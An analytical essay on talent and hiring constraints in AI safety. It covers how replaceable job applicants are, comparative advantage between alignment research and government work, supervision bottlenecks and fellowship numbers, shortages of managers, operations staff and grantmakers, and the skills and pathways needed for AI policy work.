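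That is true of the absolute gap, but the proportional gap narrows. Suppose the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 applicants then typically produces about 12.3 times as much as the median applicant, and the runner-up 8.6 times as much. Among 1,000 applicants, the figures are about 25.6 and 19.0. The absolute gap grows from 3.7 to 6.6, but the runner-up goes from 70% as good as the winner to 74%, and so is no worse a substitute. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the value at which 80,000 Hours found that the absolute gap stops growing, the runner-up is nearly 90% as good, much as in the original example.

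Nobody knows how output is distributed among people doing alignment research or policy work. 80,000 Hours had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors, and suspected that it is more unequal in research, though measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate the differences. The people who apply for a job also vary less than the population, because those with no chance of getting it don't apply and the most accomplished want something more senior.

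When an employer hires ten people at once, the tenth-best applicant is competing with the eleventh-best. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between those two was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. Someone who barely gets into a large fellowship cohort is therefore highly replaceable, however unequal the applicants are.

This assumes that the employer can tell who is best. Personnel psychologists usually find correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between later job performance and good selection methods, such as structured interviews and work samples (a correlation of 1 would be perfect prediction). If the correlation is 0.4 and scores and performance are normally distributed in a pool of 300 candidates, the top two scores will typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations, but the expected difference in performance is only 0.13. The top scorer would outperform the runner-up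 about 54% of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.8, which would be extraordinary, the figure would be about 62%.

The tests are still worth running. If scores have a 0.4 correlation with performance, the top scorer should perform more than one standard deviation above the average applicant. The tests are good at finding a strong group, but they rank the people in it poorly. 80,000 Hours checked this with a simulation in which employers misjudged productivity by a random factor, typically between 0.4 and 2.2, and the gaps shrank.

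With the more unequal of the two log-normal pools and a correlation of 0.4, the runner-up should be about 12% worse than the first choice. Employers seem to see a bigger gap. In the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent valued filling a junior post at five times the difference between the first and second choice, and a senior post at four times. That would make the runner-up worth 20% less in a junior post and 25% less in a senior one.

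The two estimates may not conflict, because the leaders were presumably thinking of value after costs. If costs use up half the value of the best person's work, a 12% gap in output becomes a 24% gap in what is left. So the leaders' answers are believable, but they are weak evidence. The respondents had half an hour for the entire survey, and some told Rethink Priorities that the questions were too difficult. An employer can't check its own answer, since it never sees how the rejected runner-up would have done. 80,000 Hours had no performance data to put into its model and hoped that readers would find some.

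### Research or government

So far the applicant has considered only one job. Many people with technical training could do either research or government work, and their best choice can depend on who else is available. Suppose there is one vacancy of each kind and two candidates, A and B.

| | Research | Government |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 2 |

A is better than B at both jobs and does better work in research than in government, but the two produce more in total if A takes the government post. A then produces 6 units and B produces 8 in research, for a total of 14. If they swap posts, A produces 10 and B produces 2, for a total of 12. A gives up 4 units by leaving research, while B would give up 6. Because A gives up less, A has a comparative advantage in government. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post that reviews about three years of writing on hiring needs, found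 some signs of a need for people like A, who combine technical and policy skills.

The result depends on the number of vacancies. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains that if each job has room for everyone at full value, people should do whatever they do best. In the example, A and B would then both do research, for a total of 18. A should go to government only if B's research, done alongside A's, would add less than 4.

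The gain from A's move also depends on B taking the research post. If A goes to government but the research post stays empty and B finds nothing useful to do, the total is 6. Suppose A can be sure of a total of 12 by staying in research. If B takes the research post with probability p, the expected total from moving is 14p + 6(1 − p), which exceeds 12 only if p is above 75%. A would need to know quite a lot about B and the research employer to be that confident.

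The same logic applies to who should donate. In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours, the weaker candidates should donate even though they can give less. There are 30 stronger candidates, who could each produce 3 units of direct work or give $4, and 30 weaker ones, who could each produce 1 unit or give $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If the weaker group donates, its $60 pays for all 30 stronger candidates, who produce 90 units. If 20 of the stronger group donate instead, their $80 pays for the remaining 40 people, who produce only 60 units.

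People have occasionally made this comparison in practice. When 80,000 Hours was new, Benjamin Todd and a colleague, Matt, were each considering whether to run it or to earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn relatively more, and this was one reason Todd became chief executive. The comparison was easier because they knew each other and had only two jobs to consider.

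An applicant to a government agency has no such knowledge. The values in the table are invented, and small errors in them would change the answer. If A is worth 4 in government instead of 6, the two arrangements tie at 12. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what annual donation it would value as much as the applicant's work, and what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. The second question is easier to answer. When Rethink Priorities asked leaders for dollar values, the replies to a single question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Some of that spread reflects real differences between organisations, but nobody could use estimates that vary this much to detect an advantage of 14 to 12.

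People also misjudge themselves, often because they compare themselves with the wrong people. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, another forum post, describes someone whose friends all start new projects and seem better at it. That person may still have a comparative advantage in starting projects, because few people outside that circle can do it. An alignment researcher surrounded by brilliant programmers could easily underrate themselves in the same way when considering a government job for which hardly any other applicant can program.

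Low motivation can also cancel the gain. If A dislikes government work and does a third less of it as a result, the 6 becomes 4 and the advantage is gone. MacAskill discussed burnout among people who take lucrative jobs they hate in order to donate. He agreed that it should lower their expected donations, but thought it didn't undermine his core argument because it came from weakness of will. That may be a fair philosophical point, but A still does less work, whatever the reason.

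Advice can fail even when all its numbers are right. If A and B both read that government is short of technical people and both apply for the single post, the total is at most 6.

### Planning as a group

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* answers the crowding problem with the "portfolio approach", a name it credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. People with shared aims list the best opportunities open to the group and work out the ideal division of people among them. Each person then looks for the move that would bring the group closer to that division. The article contrasts this with "single-player" thinking, in which a person treats everyone else's choices as fixed and takes the best remaining opportunity.

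The portfolio approach deliberately spreads people across fields, because each field has diminishing returns. The first $10 million spent on alignment research probably does more than raising spending from $100 million to $110 million. As a rough illustration, 80,000 Hours would put 40% of the effective altruism movement into its most effective area, 23% into the next one or two, and 12% into research on priorities, but warns that any of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points. A doctor who thinks AI is a bigger problem than pandemics might still do best to work on pandemics, because few others in the movement have medical training.

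This is a good reply to the crowding objection but a poor one to the objection that nobody knows the values, because a group plan needs an estimate for every person in every job, which is more information than an individual decision needs. 80,000 Hours accepts that nobody can work out the ideal allocation in practice. It recommends starting with the job in which a person would do most good if nobody else reacted, and adjusting only where there is evidence about other people's skills. That seems about right, and for most applicants the adjustment will be small.

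A portfolio also needs people who agree on its purpose. Respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey wanted to spend between about 5% and 45% of the movement's money on AI safety, even though they were all at the same invitation-only meeting.

Agreement is even rarer in government hiring. The other applicants for a testing job at CAISI may never have heard of effective altruism, and they won't change their career plans because A has applied. If A gets the job, the runner-up probably returns to other work, and no alignment group gains a researcher. A's counterfactual impact is then close to the gap between what A and the runner-up would achieve in the job, minus whatever A would have achieved in research. The gap could be very large if the runner-up can't test a model at all, and close to zero if the runner-up is another good machine-learning engineer.

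## Why alignment research cannot absorb all its applicants

Alignment research turns away many good applicants largely because it has too few experienced researchers to supervise them. An unsupervised junior researcher may spend months on a question that a senior colleague would have dropped in an afternoon. A field's absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers it can supervise and put to use at once, therefore depends heavily on how many senior people it has and how much time they can spare.

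### What employers told MATS

The best evidence on this comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with working researchers for about ten weeks. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government bodies. MATS published the results in 2026.

Employers complained mainly about supervision. Even those with money find that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. So they look for people who need hardly any supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and be useful right away. MATS calls this "hyper-selectivity". A bad hire also uses up mentoring time that the employer can't replace.

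Employers want to know what a candidate is like to work with. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose judgement they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications. Academic references count for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers most want to see research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop unpromising ones without guidance, and they find it the hardest skill to teach.

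Fellowships help because they let employers watch someone work. But some interviewees found that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

A shortage of supervisors doesn't explain every case. Some large organisations had managers with time to spare but couldn't get approval for more posts. Frontier AI companies also move their own engineers, who already know the codebase, into many of the jobs that involve putting safety research into products.

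MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and doesn't say how many of the 23 blamed supervision. It chose the organisations itself and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. It also has a stake in the subject, since it trains junior researchers and relies on donations. Still, the central finding is more believable because it is awkward for such an organisation to report that employers can't take many more juniors. The proposed remedies deserve a little more suspicion, because MATS could supply several of them, such as standard evaluations written by mentors.

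### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In early 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS to check the common claim that a lack of research leaders was the main constraint on AI safety. They found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate", and mostly true of mid-sized organisations that needed more people to lead teams.

They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors think up new research agendas, using their own theories about how advanced AI might go wrong. Iterators run experiments quickly and let each result guide the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects, or at explaining the work to others. Different employers wanted different types:

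| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

A small organisation usually exists to pursue one Connector's idea, so it needs people to test that idea and has little use for a second Connector. At around 20 staff, the founders can no longer manage everybody, and the organisation starts looking for Amplifiers. According to yams, many interviewees asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. But many inexperienced Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, so an applicant with a grand new theory and no track record had poor prospects.

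One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is a good one, because employers can report their own vacancies but not the need for organisations that nobody has founded yet. yams agreed that the study had deliberately included little about such organisations.

A reader from Anthropic thought the study underrated managers. The company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, had written in April 2024 that management capacity would probably limit its growth. In reply, yams estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team needs few managers but can lose a lot if it lacks one. If the organisation couldn't have hired those people without the manager, and the manager gets credit for half their output, the manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees.

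In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators most. But a majority of the technical organisations in the second study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, largely because they expected AI to take over routine experiments. This forecast deserves little weight, because the 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs and MATS has not formally checked how accurate its first report proved.

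### How fast supervisors can multiply

Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who each train three juniors. After three years of training, 30% of the juniors become seniors who can supervise others, and the rest leave or do work that doesn't involve supervising anyone. The 300 juniors produce 90 new seniors, so the number of seniors grows to 190 in three years, or by about 24% a year.

In general, the yearly growth rate is (1 + jp)^(1/T) − 1, where j is the number of juniors per senior, p is the share who become seniors and T is the length of training in years. The number of applicants does not appear in the formula. If applications rise from 1,000 to 10,000, the field can choose more promising juniors, which may raise p, but it still has only 300 places.

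| Assumptions | Seniors after three years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Three juniors each, 30% become seniors, three years of training | 190 | 24% |
| Five juniors each | 250 | 36% |
| Half of the juniors become seniors | 250 | 36% |
| Training takes two years | 262 | 38% |
| A tenth of the original seniors leave each year | 163 | 18% |
| 30 experienced outsiders also join over the three years | 220 | 30% |

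Each row after the first changes only one assumption. Cutting a year from training raises growth slightly more than increasing the number of juniors per senior from three to five. The gain from taking more juniors is also easily lost, because each of them gets less attention. If only 18% of them became seniors as a result, growth would fall back to 24%.

These inputs are invented, and real ratios vary a lot. A full-time manager with ten juniors would give growth of 59%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each cohort, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, which would give growth of 11%. But many MATS mentors have research jobs elsewhere and supervise fellows on the side, so the ratio is low mostly because they have little time to supervise.

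McAleese's counts imply that the technical workforce has grown by 21% to 26% a year, close to the figure in the first row. This supports the model only weakly, since other values of j, p and T would fit just as well.

The model also gives a rough number of yearly openings. If McAleese's 600 technical staff were 150 seniors with three juniors each, there would be 285 seniors and 855 juniors three years later. All 855 juniors would have started during those three years, so about 285 junior places would open each year.

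### Thousands of fellows

Fellowships produce far more people than that. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) estimated in spring that research fellowships would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Both figures are rough. According to a footnote, the first is projected from public and private information, with actual data only up to late 2024, and covers 20 programmes, including some in policy and some that are part-time.

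The projection may also count some people twice. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) describes "fellowship hopping", in which people go from one fellowship to the next without taking a permanent job. But even if only half the graduates were separate people looking for technical research jobs, there would still be about four for each of the 285 openings.

MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers, or 5.5%. A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a programme turns away people who would have done well, since most applicants might be unsuitable.

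MATS's records suggest that it does turn such people away, because applications poorly predict later performance. MATS (2026) compared application materials with mentors' later ratings of fellows. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the ratings. That weak correlation is partly a statistical effect, because only people who got in have ratings, and if nearly all of them code well, the small differences between their scores can't predict much. Even so, the last few people admitted are probably hard to distinguish from the best of those rejected.

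Growth has also led to an argument about the quality of participants. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, has said that the bar rose with every programme for four years. A critic replied that the median participant had obviously got worse, and that by the end of a recent programme half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Mentors' average ratings fit neither account, as they stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But mentors may grade fellows against others in the same cohort, which would hide a change in either direction. Both could also be right, because Kidd was talking mainly about technical ability and the critic about understanding of the risks.

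Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which is hard to explain if supervision is the only limit. Either the programmes think the remaining applicants aren't good enough, or they can't find the good ones in time. Some get thousands of applications per cohort and can spend very little time on each. So selecting applicants seems to be a second limit, at least for the largest programmes, and adding mentors alone would not remove it.

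### Does the field train too many researchers?

In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), Chris Clay argued that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though people in the field broadly agree that research is not the most neglected career. Fellowship numbers support his first claim. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* counts about seven fellowships for other work, such as journalism, founding organisations and government policy, with around 300 fellows in total in 2026. On these figures, nearly nine in ten fellows are in research programmes.

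Employers advertise for a much wider range of skills. An analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security posts, listed on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026, used the board's skill labels, and a post can have more than one label.

| Skill | All 3,654 posts | 645 posts at AI companies | 349 leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
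| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

Management was a main skill in 14% of all posts and 52% of leadership posts.

Comparing nine in ten fellows with 43% of posts exaggerates the mismatch. Software engineers and security specialists learn their trade in ordinary companies and may not need a fellowship. Adverts also don't measure shortage, since a post with five suitable applicants looks the same on a job board as one with 500. Some adverts cover several vacancies, and employers fill many senior posts without advertising.

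The number of suitable applicants per job would be a better measure. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements: strong commitment to the mission, general competence and a good knowledge of AI safety. These figures are anecdotes from organisations in the network of Kairos and Constellation, two groups that support newcomers to the field. The article also announced the groups' new residency for 15 to 30 generalists, the field's term for people who run programmes, projects and organisations. The groups therefore had a reason to stress this shortage, though they were careful not to claim that generalists matter more than researchers.

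Decent evidence also suggests that the field can use more researchers of the right kind. Employers in both MATS studies wanted more Iterators, and MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. Kairos and Constellation themselves thought the returns from additional researchers were falling mainly "outside the top 10% of research talent". The field probably trains too many people who still need close supervision, but it doesn't seem to have too many who can work independently, let alone supervise others.

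### Managers, security specialists and operators

A good research manager can give senior researchers more time to supervise by taking over planning, coaching and personnel problems. A senior researcher might then train five juniors instead of three, which would raise growth from 24% to 36% in the model above. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Kidd said these jobs are hard to fill because they require both management experience and some familiarity with the research, and because most people who care about AI safety want to do research themselves. Research managers don't have to be great researchers. Former project managers and executive coaches can do well, and Kidd thought that someone who had built and run a team of more than 30 could be very useful even with little experience of AI.

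AI companies placed nearly half of the adverts for security skills (314 of 683). Few programmes train people specifically for AI security. That may matter less than it seems, because companies can recruit from the much larger general security industry, though the adverts can't show whether they succeed.

In operations, the most serious shortage seems to be of senior people. A nonprofit without a capable head of operations may be unable to add researchers even if it has the money and the supervisors. Some evidence comes from seven interviews and one written reply, gathered in 2026 from people who run or staff AI safety organisations. One person who matches candidates with employers said about half of the roles they handled in a year were close to operations. Others described researchers who had become managers out of a sense of duty, and operations teams whose work needed correcting because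 nobody on them had an operations background. But the head of one small, established research organisation said hiring for operations was no longer among its main problems, because a personal referral had filled its last vacancy.

Most of these organisations hired through personal connections, which makes the shortage hard to measure. An employer with good contacts may see no shortage even when capable outsiders struggle to get hired. The interviewers were trying to move from general management into AI safety, and said this made them more likely to see a gap.

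*New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 more people, of whom 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven were leaders or recruiters within it. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager said that rounds routinely produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance at once. Yet some posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post vacant than risk a bad hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

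The 20 good candidates are hard to reconcile with the zero to five that Kairos and Constellation reported. Employers may have different experiences, and they may also be counting different things, since a candidate who looks ready on paper can do badly in a trial. One organisation found people with impressive operations careers "surprisingly underperformant" in its work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Still, an employer that sees 20 promising people per round and hires none has a problem with its hiring process that more applicants won't fix.

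The evidence from applicants is probably too pessimistic. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading the first set of findings, which described how hard it was to enter the field. People who had found a job easily also had less reason to reply.

### Weeks or years to learn the field

Much of this depends on how long an experienced outsider needs to learn about AI safety. Several leaders in the first set of interviews thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in a few weeks, whereas a young person who already knew the field would need years to develop professional judgement. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions. That person learned the essentials within weeks and made the organisation much more effective. The 2024 study by yams and colleagues also found that organisations often succeed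 in hiring Amplifiers with little exposure to the field, but that Iterators from outside could need six months or more of training and that hiring Connectors from outside was "nearly impossible".

A reader who used to run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand argued that newcomers could learn that fast only with a great deal of individual mentoring, and doubted that anyone provides it. The reader thought people who disagreed probably had low standards. An accountant might do well without knowing the field's arguments, but a talented manager will expect promotion and eventually have to decide which research the organisation should fund.

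Kairos and Constellation make a similar distinction between "hard ops", such as finance and law, and "soft ops", such as running a research programme. They think employers can hire ordinary professionals for hard ops, but soft ops needs people who can recognise valuable opportunities that an outsider would miss. The interviewees disagreed most about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a research background, and another thought seniority mattered more.

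The distinction settles part of the dispute, because the two sides often have different jobs in mind. Someone can learn in a few weeks who the main organisations are and what they work on. Learning to tell a promising research agenda from a hopeless one takes much longer, and some people inside the field never learn to. The remaining question is a factual one about jobs that fall between these two, and there is very little evidence on it. One successful hire can't show how often such hires fail, and no one seems to have compared insiders and outsiders in the same job after a year.

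Employers may also be judging outsiders by the wrong criteria. Five people involved in hiring described questions about a candidate's values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as whether the candidate had attended certain events or knew the vocabulary. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, much of it in government, wrote that several people in AI safety had called former officials too rigid and rule-bound for the field. If some employers reject people for reasons like these, there are more experienced managers available than those employers think. In the model, adding 30 such people over three years to a field of 100 seniors would raise the field's growth from 24% to 30% a year.

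### Founders and grantmakers

New organisations could take some of the people existing ones can't. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders, and that this slows its growth. He accepted that faster growth might lower the average quality of research but expected it to do more good overall. If growth went badly, funders could slow it by making fewer grants. Kidd, who has founded an AI safety organisation, declared the conflict of interest. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders.

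Several experienced people objected that founding is a bad first job in AI safety. Founders must repeatedly make hard judgements about what is worth doing, with no mentor and little clear feedback when they are wrong. Founders also come from the same small group as supervisors. If a senior researcher leaves a team of three juniors to start an organisation with room for four, the field gains only one place, at least at first. A founder from outside the field would not leave a team without a supervisor, but may lack the necessary judgement. No solid data show that founders are scarce, and incubators do not seem to have published figures on whether they struggle to find good founders.

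The evidence for a shortage of grantmakers is better, though most of it comes from grantmakers. In March 2026, someone who had recently left Coefficient Giving estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full-time. They spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. They also expected more than $1 billion in grants during 2026, which would be at least $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker.

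In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving wrote that it routinely hires fewer people than it plans to and had just extended an application deadline because too few people had applied. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise sit unspent for another year. The job requires at least a basic understanding of the field and depends mainly on good judgement of people and projects, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

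The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. Plenty of bright young people want such jobs, and he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, recruits temporary grantmakers, who have sometimes included Alexander. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, a large foundation should be able to do the same.

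Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation it likes can still be short of money because it wants other donors, its next project falls below the foundation's standard, or its request is waiting for review. The new staff would also spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to start it, which takes far longer than judging an application. This answer is reasonable for new projects but less convincing for established organisations whose requests are waiting, where temporary staff might well help.

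Alexander had also heard that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. Coefficient Giving disagreed, and pointed to four people it had hired early in their careers who soon directed a lot of money. Another reader noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. But Coefficient Giving could hire only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them.

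## What AI policy work needs from the people who do it

In alignment research, the scarcest people are those who can supervise others. Employers in AI policy complain instead that many applicants understand AI well but have never worked in a government and don't know how governments make decisions. That is hard to learn from books, and few places let people learn it on the job.

### From an idea to a law

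A proposal might require companies to have their most capable models tested for dangerous abilities before release. Turning it into law would take at least five kinds of work, suited to different types of people.

AI policy work first needs researchers. A technical researcher works out which models a rule should cover and which tests give reliable results. A legal researcher finds out whether any agency could already order such tests and whether the courts would allow it. Both need deep knowledge of one subject and the patience to read long documents.

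Someone then has to draft the bill. The drafter has to define "the most capable models" in a way that company lawyers can't easily get around and that will still make sense after two more years of progress. The drafter also has to settle who enforces the rule, who pays for the tests and what happens to state laws on the same subject.

Advisers explain the proposal to the officials who will decide on it. The employers who spoke to MATS said governance work is largely this kind of explanation, in meetings, memos and briefs for people with no technical training. An adviser who gets one page and ten minutes of a senator's time has to know which few caveats to keep.

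To win votes, lobbyists need to know which offices are undecided and what each would want in return, and they have to visit those offices repeatedly. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought the best lobbyists were extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and can quickly tell what they are feeling. People who choose careers in solitary reading and writing often lack those traits.

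Public advocates try to get voters to raise AI policy with their legislators. They have to interest people who have never thought about model testing, without exaggerating so much that experts disown them.

### How a sound proposal fails

Much of what drafters, advisers and lobbyists know is tacit, meaning they can use it but would struggle to write it down. Anyone can look up which committee oversees which agency, but it is harder to learn whose advice the chair trusts, whether an official who calls an idea "interesting" is rejecting it, or when to settle for part of a proposal.

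Suppose a researcher drafts the testing bill and gives CAISI the power to block any model that fails. The tests are well designed, and CAISI employs the right kind of experts. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly writes standards that companies adopt voluntarily. Companies also give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. Its managers might quietly tell congressional staff that they don't want the power, because companies would start sending lawyers to meetings instead of engineers.

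The researcher has also found a sponsor on the House science committee, because that committee oversees NIST. But a power to keep products off the market would probably also bring in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much business regulation. Nobody on that committee has heard of the researcher's bill, and its chair is writing a rival one, so the researcher's bill dies without a hearing.

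An experienced aide might have spotted both problems in an afternoon, whereas better research on the tests would have made no difference. The aide could have put voluntary testing and enforcement in separate bills, or gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee first.

This example is invented, but it fits what MATS heard. Its interviewees said the main skills gap in governance was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how regulators make rules. They could learn most of that from a good textbook in a few weeks. The interviewees also said that successful candidates have some abilities that can't be learned that way, such as building relationships with people who disagree with them, accepting partial wins and putting up with frustrating procedures. Teichman,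 MATS's interviewer, saw demand for people who can take a high-level idea and get a government to carry it out.

This finding is based on interviews with only a few policy employers. MATS doesn't say how many of its 23 interviews were about governance, but they were a minority, so there were at most 11. Employers who have worked in government may also overrate government experience. Still, the finding is plausible, because a newcomer's mistakes can make an office less willing to work with the newcomer's colleagues later.

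### Ways in

MATS recommends placing newcomers in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which it considers far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. Two American fellowships already do this.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work full-time in Washington for one to two years. It trains them and helps them find a host in the executive branch, in Congress or at a think tank. A listing for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* offered fellows $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, and reported that every fellow had found a placement.

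Competition for fellowship places is severe. The latest round drew well over 1,000 applications, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Program Director (Talent)*. The programme has just over 100 fellows and alumni in total, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Even if the latest round had accepted that many people, it would have taken fewer than one applicant in ten.

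TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its 2026 cohort, the 16th, has 15 fellows, who work for individual members and committees in both chambers, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Their backgrounds include defence technology, data science and climate resilience, and they advise on privacy, cybersecurity and energy as well as AI. Even if each worked for a different member, they would reach fewer than 3% of the 535 voting members of Congress.

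The Talos Fellowship does something similar in Europe. It combines online training and time in Brussels with paid placements of several months, typically at think tanks. A think tank is a good place to learn the substance of European AI policy, but fellows there probably learn less about how officials make decisions than they would by working beside them.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, reports that everyone who had completed Horizon's fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. But most people who compete this hard for a policy fellowship already wanted a policy career, and that category covers many jobs. Comparing fellows with the finalists Horizon turned down would show much more about what the fellowship adds, and no one seems to have published such a comparison.

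Horizon's programme could make a large difference to Congress even if each fellow makes only a small difference by applying. A congressional office with a tight budget might never pay for a machine-learning expert, so a free fellow probably doesn't displace another expert there. The individual fellow is still quite replaceable, since hundreds of others wanted the place.

People who are unsure about policy work can attend a short workshop to find out whether it appeals to them, though a few days won't teach them how to do it. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised three days in Washington, with all travel paid, where participants meet officials, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. The previous year's workshop had 42 participants.

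Fellowships of this kind have become more common. A field-builder who reviewed them in spring 2026 counted roughly 15 to 20 for policy and governance, with somewhere in the mid-hundreds of graduates a year in total. At least a few had left places empty, as had some research fellowships.

The other way to get people with both kinds of knowledge is to hire someone with political experience and teach them about AI. Green-Lowe pointed out in June 2025 that Washington was full of capable people looking for work, including dismissed civil servants and Democrats whose party had lost power. A former committee aide could learn the basics of model testing in a few months, much less time than an engineer would need to learn what the aide knows. The aide might not be able to judge a technical dispute, but could ask someone who can.

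### Passports and addresses

Citizenship, security clearance and location limit which jobs people can take much more in AI policy than in alignment research. Most jobs in US federal agencies require citizenship, and many that involve defence or intelligence also require a clearance. A Canadian researcher might be able to work at a Washington think tank but not in a federal testing job in the same city. Some government posts also require a degree in law or policy.

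Policy staff usually have to live near the institution they want to influence. People who work on American policy need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and people who work on European policy need to spend it in Brussels. Their contacts and tacit knowledge also don't transfer well between institutions. A person who knows exactly how the European Parliament amends a bill is close to a beginner in the US Senate. So London can have a surplus of policy researchers while a post in Washington stays empty.

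### Papers or lobbying

CAIP ran out of money in 2025. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series written that spring and summer, Green-Lowe argued that its closure was part of a wider mistake. He thought funders were paying for far too many policy papers and far too little lobbying.

He went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on US AI governance and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

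Green-Lowe's main argument is that research on AI governance changes what companies do only if someone persuades lawmakers to act on it, so it supports advocacy in the way that surveying supports building. In his analogy, a building firm with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but two friends building a house should both pick up hammers. He also listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or championed in Congress.

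He expressed the value of the field's work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If Q rises in proportion to the number of researchers and P to the number of advocates, one more advocate adds 202.5 units of value, 3.6 times the 55.75 that one more researcher adds. The best split of the same 258 people would be about 129 of each, which would raise the product by 48%.

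That supports moving people into advocacy, but not Green-Lowe's stronger claim that advocates should outnumber researchers. The stronger claim requires research to have diminishing returns that advocacy lacks. This is plausible, since a paper stays useful for years after its author moves on, while a lobbyist loses contacts as officials leave office. However, P can be negative. A clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, whereas a useless paper mostly wastes its author's time.

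The headcount has weaknesses too. Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, so a "policy analyst" who spends half the week briefing congressional aides counts as a researcher. He tried to correct for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals, which gave him about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. He left out government staff, including every Horizon and TechCongress fellow inside Congress. He also kept his list of names private, so nobody can easily check the sorting. The imbalance is probably real, but the evidence fits a ratio of two to one as well as it fits four to one.

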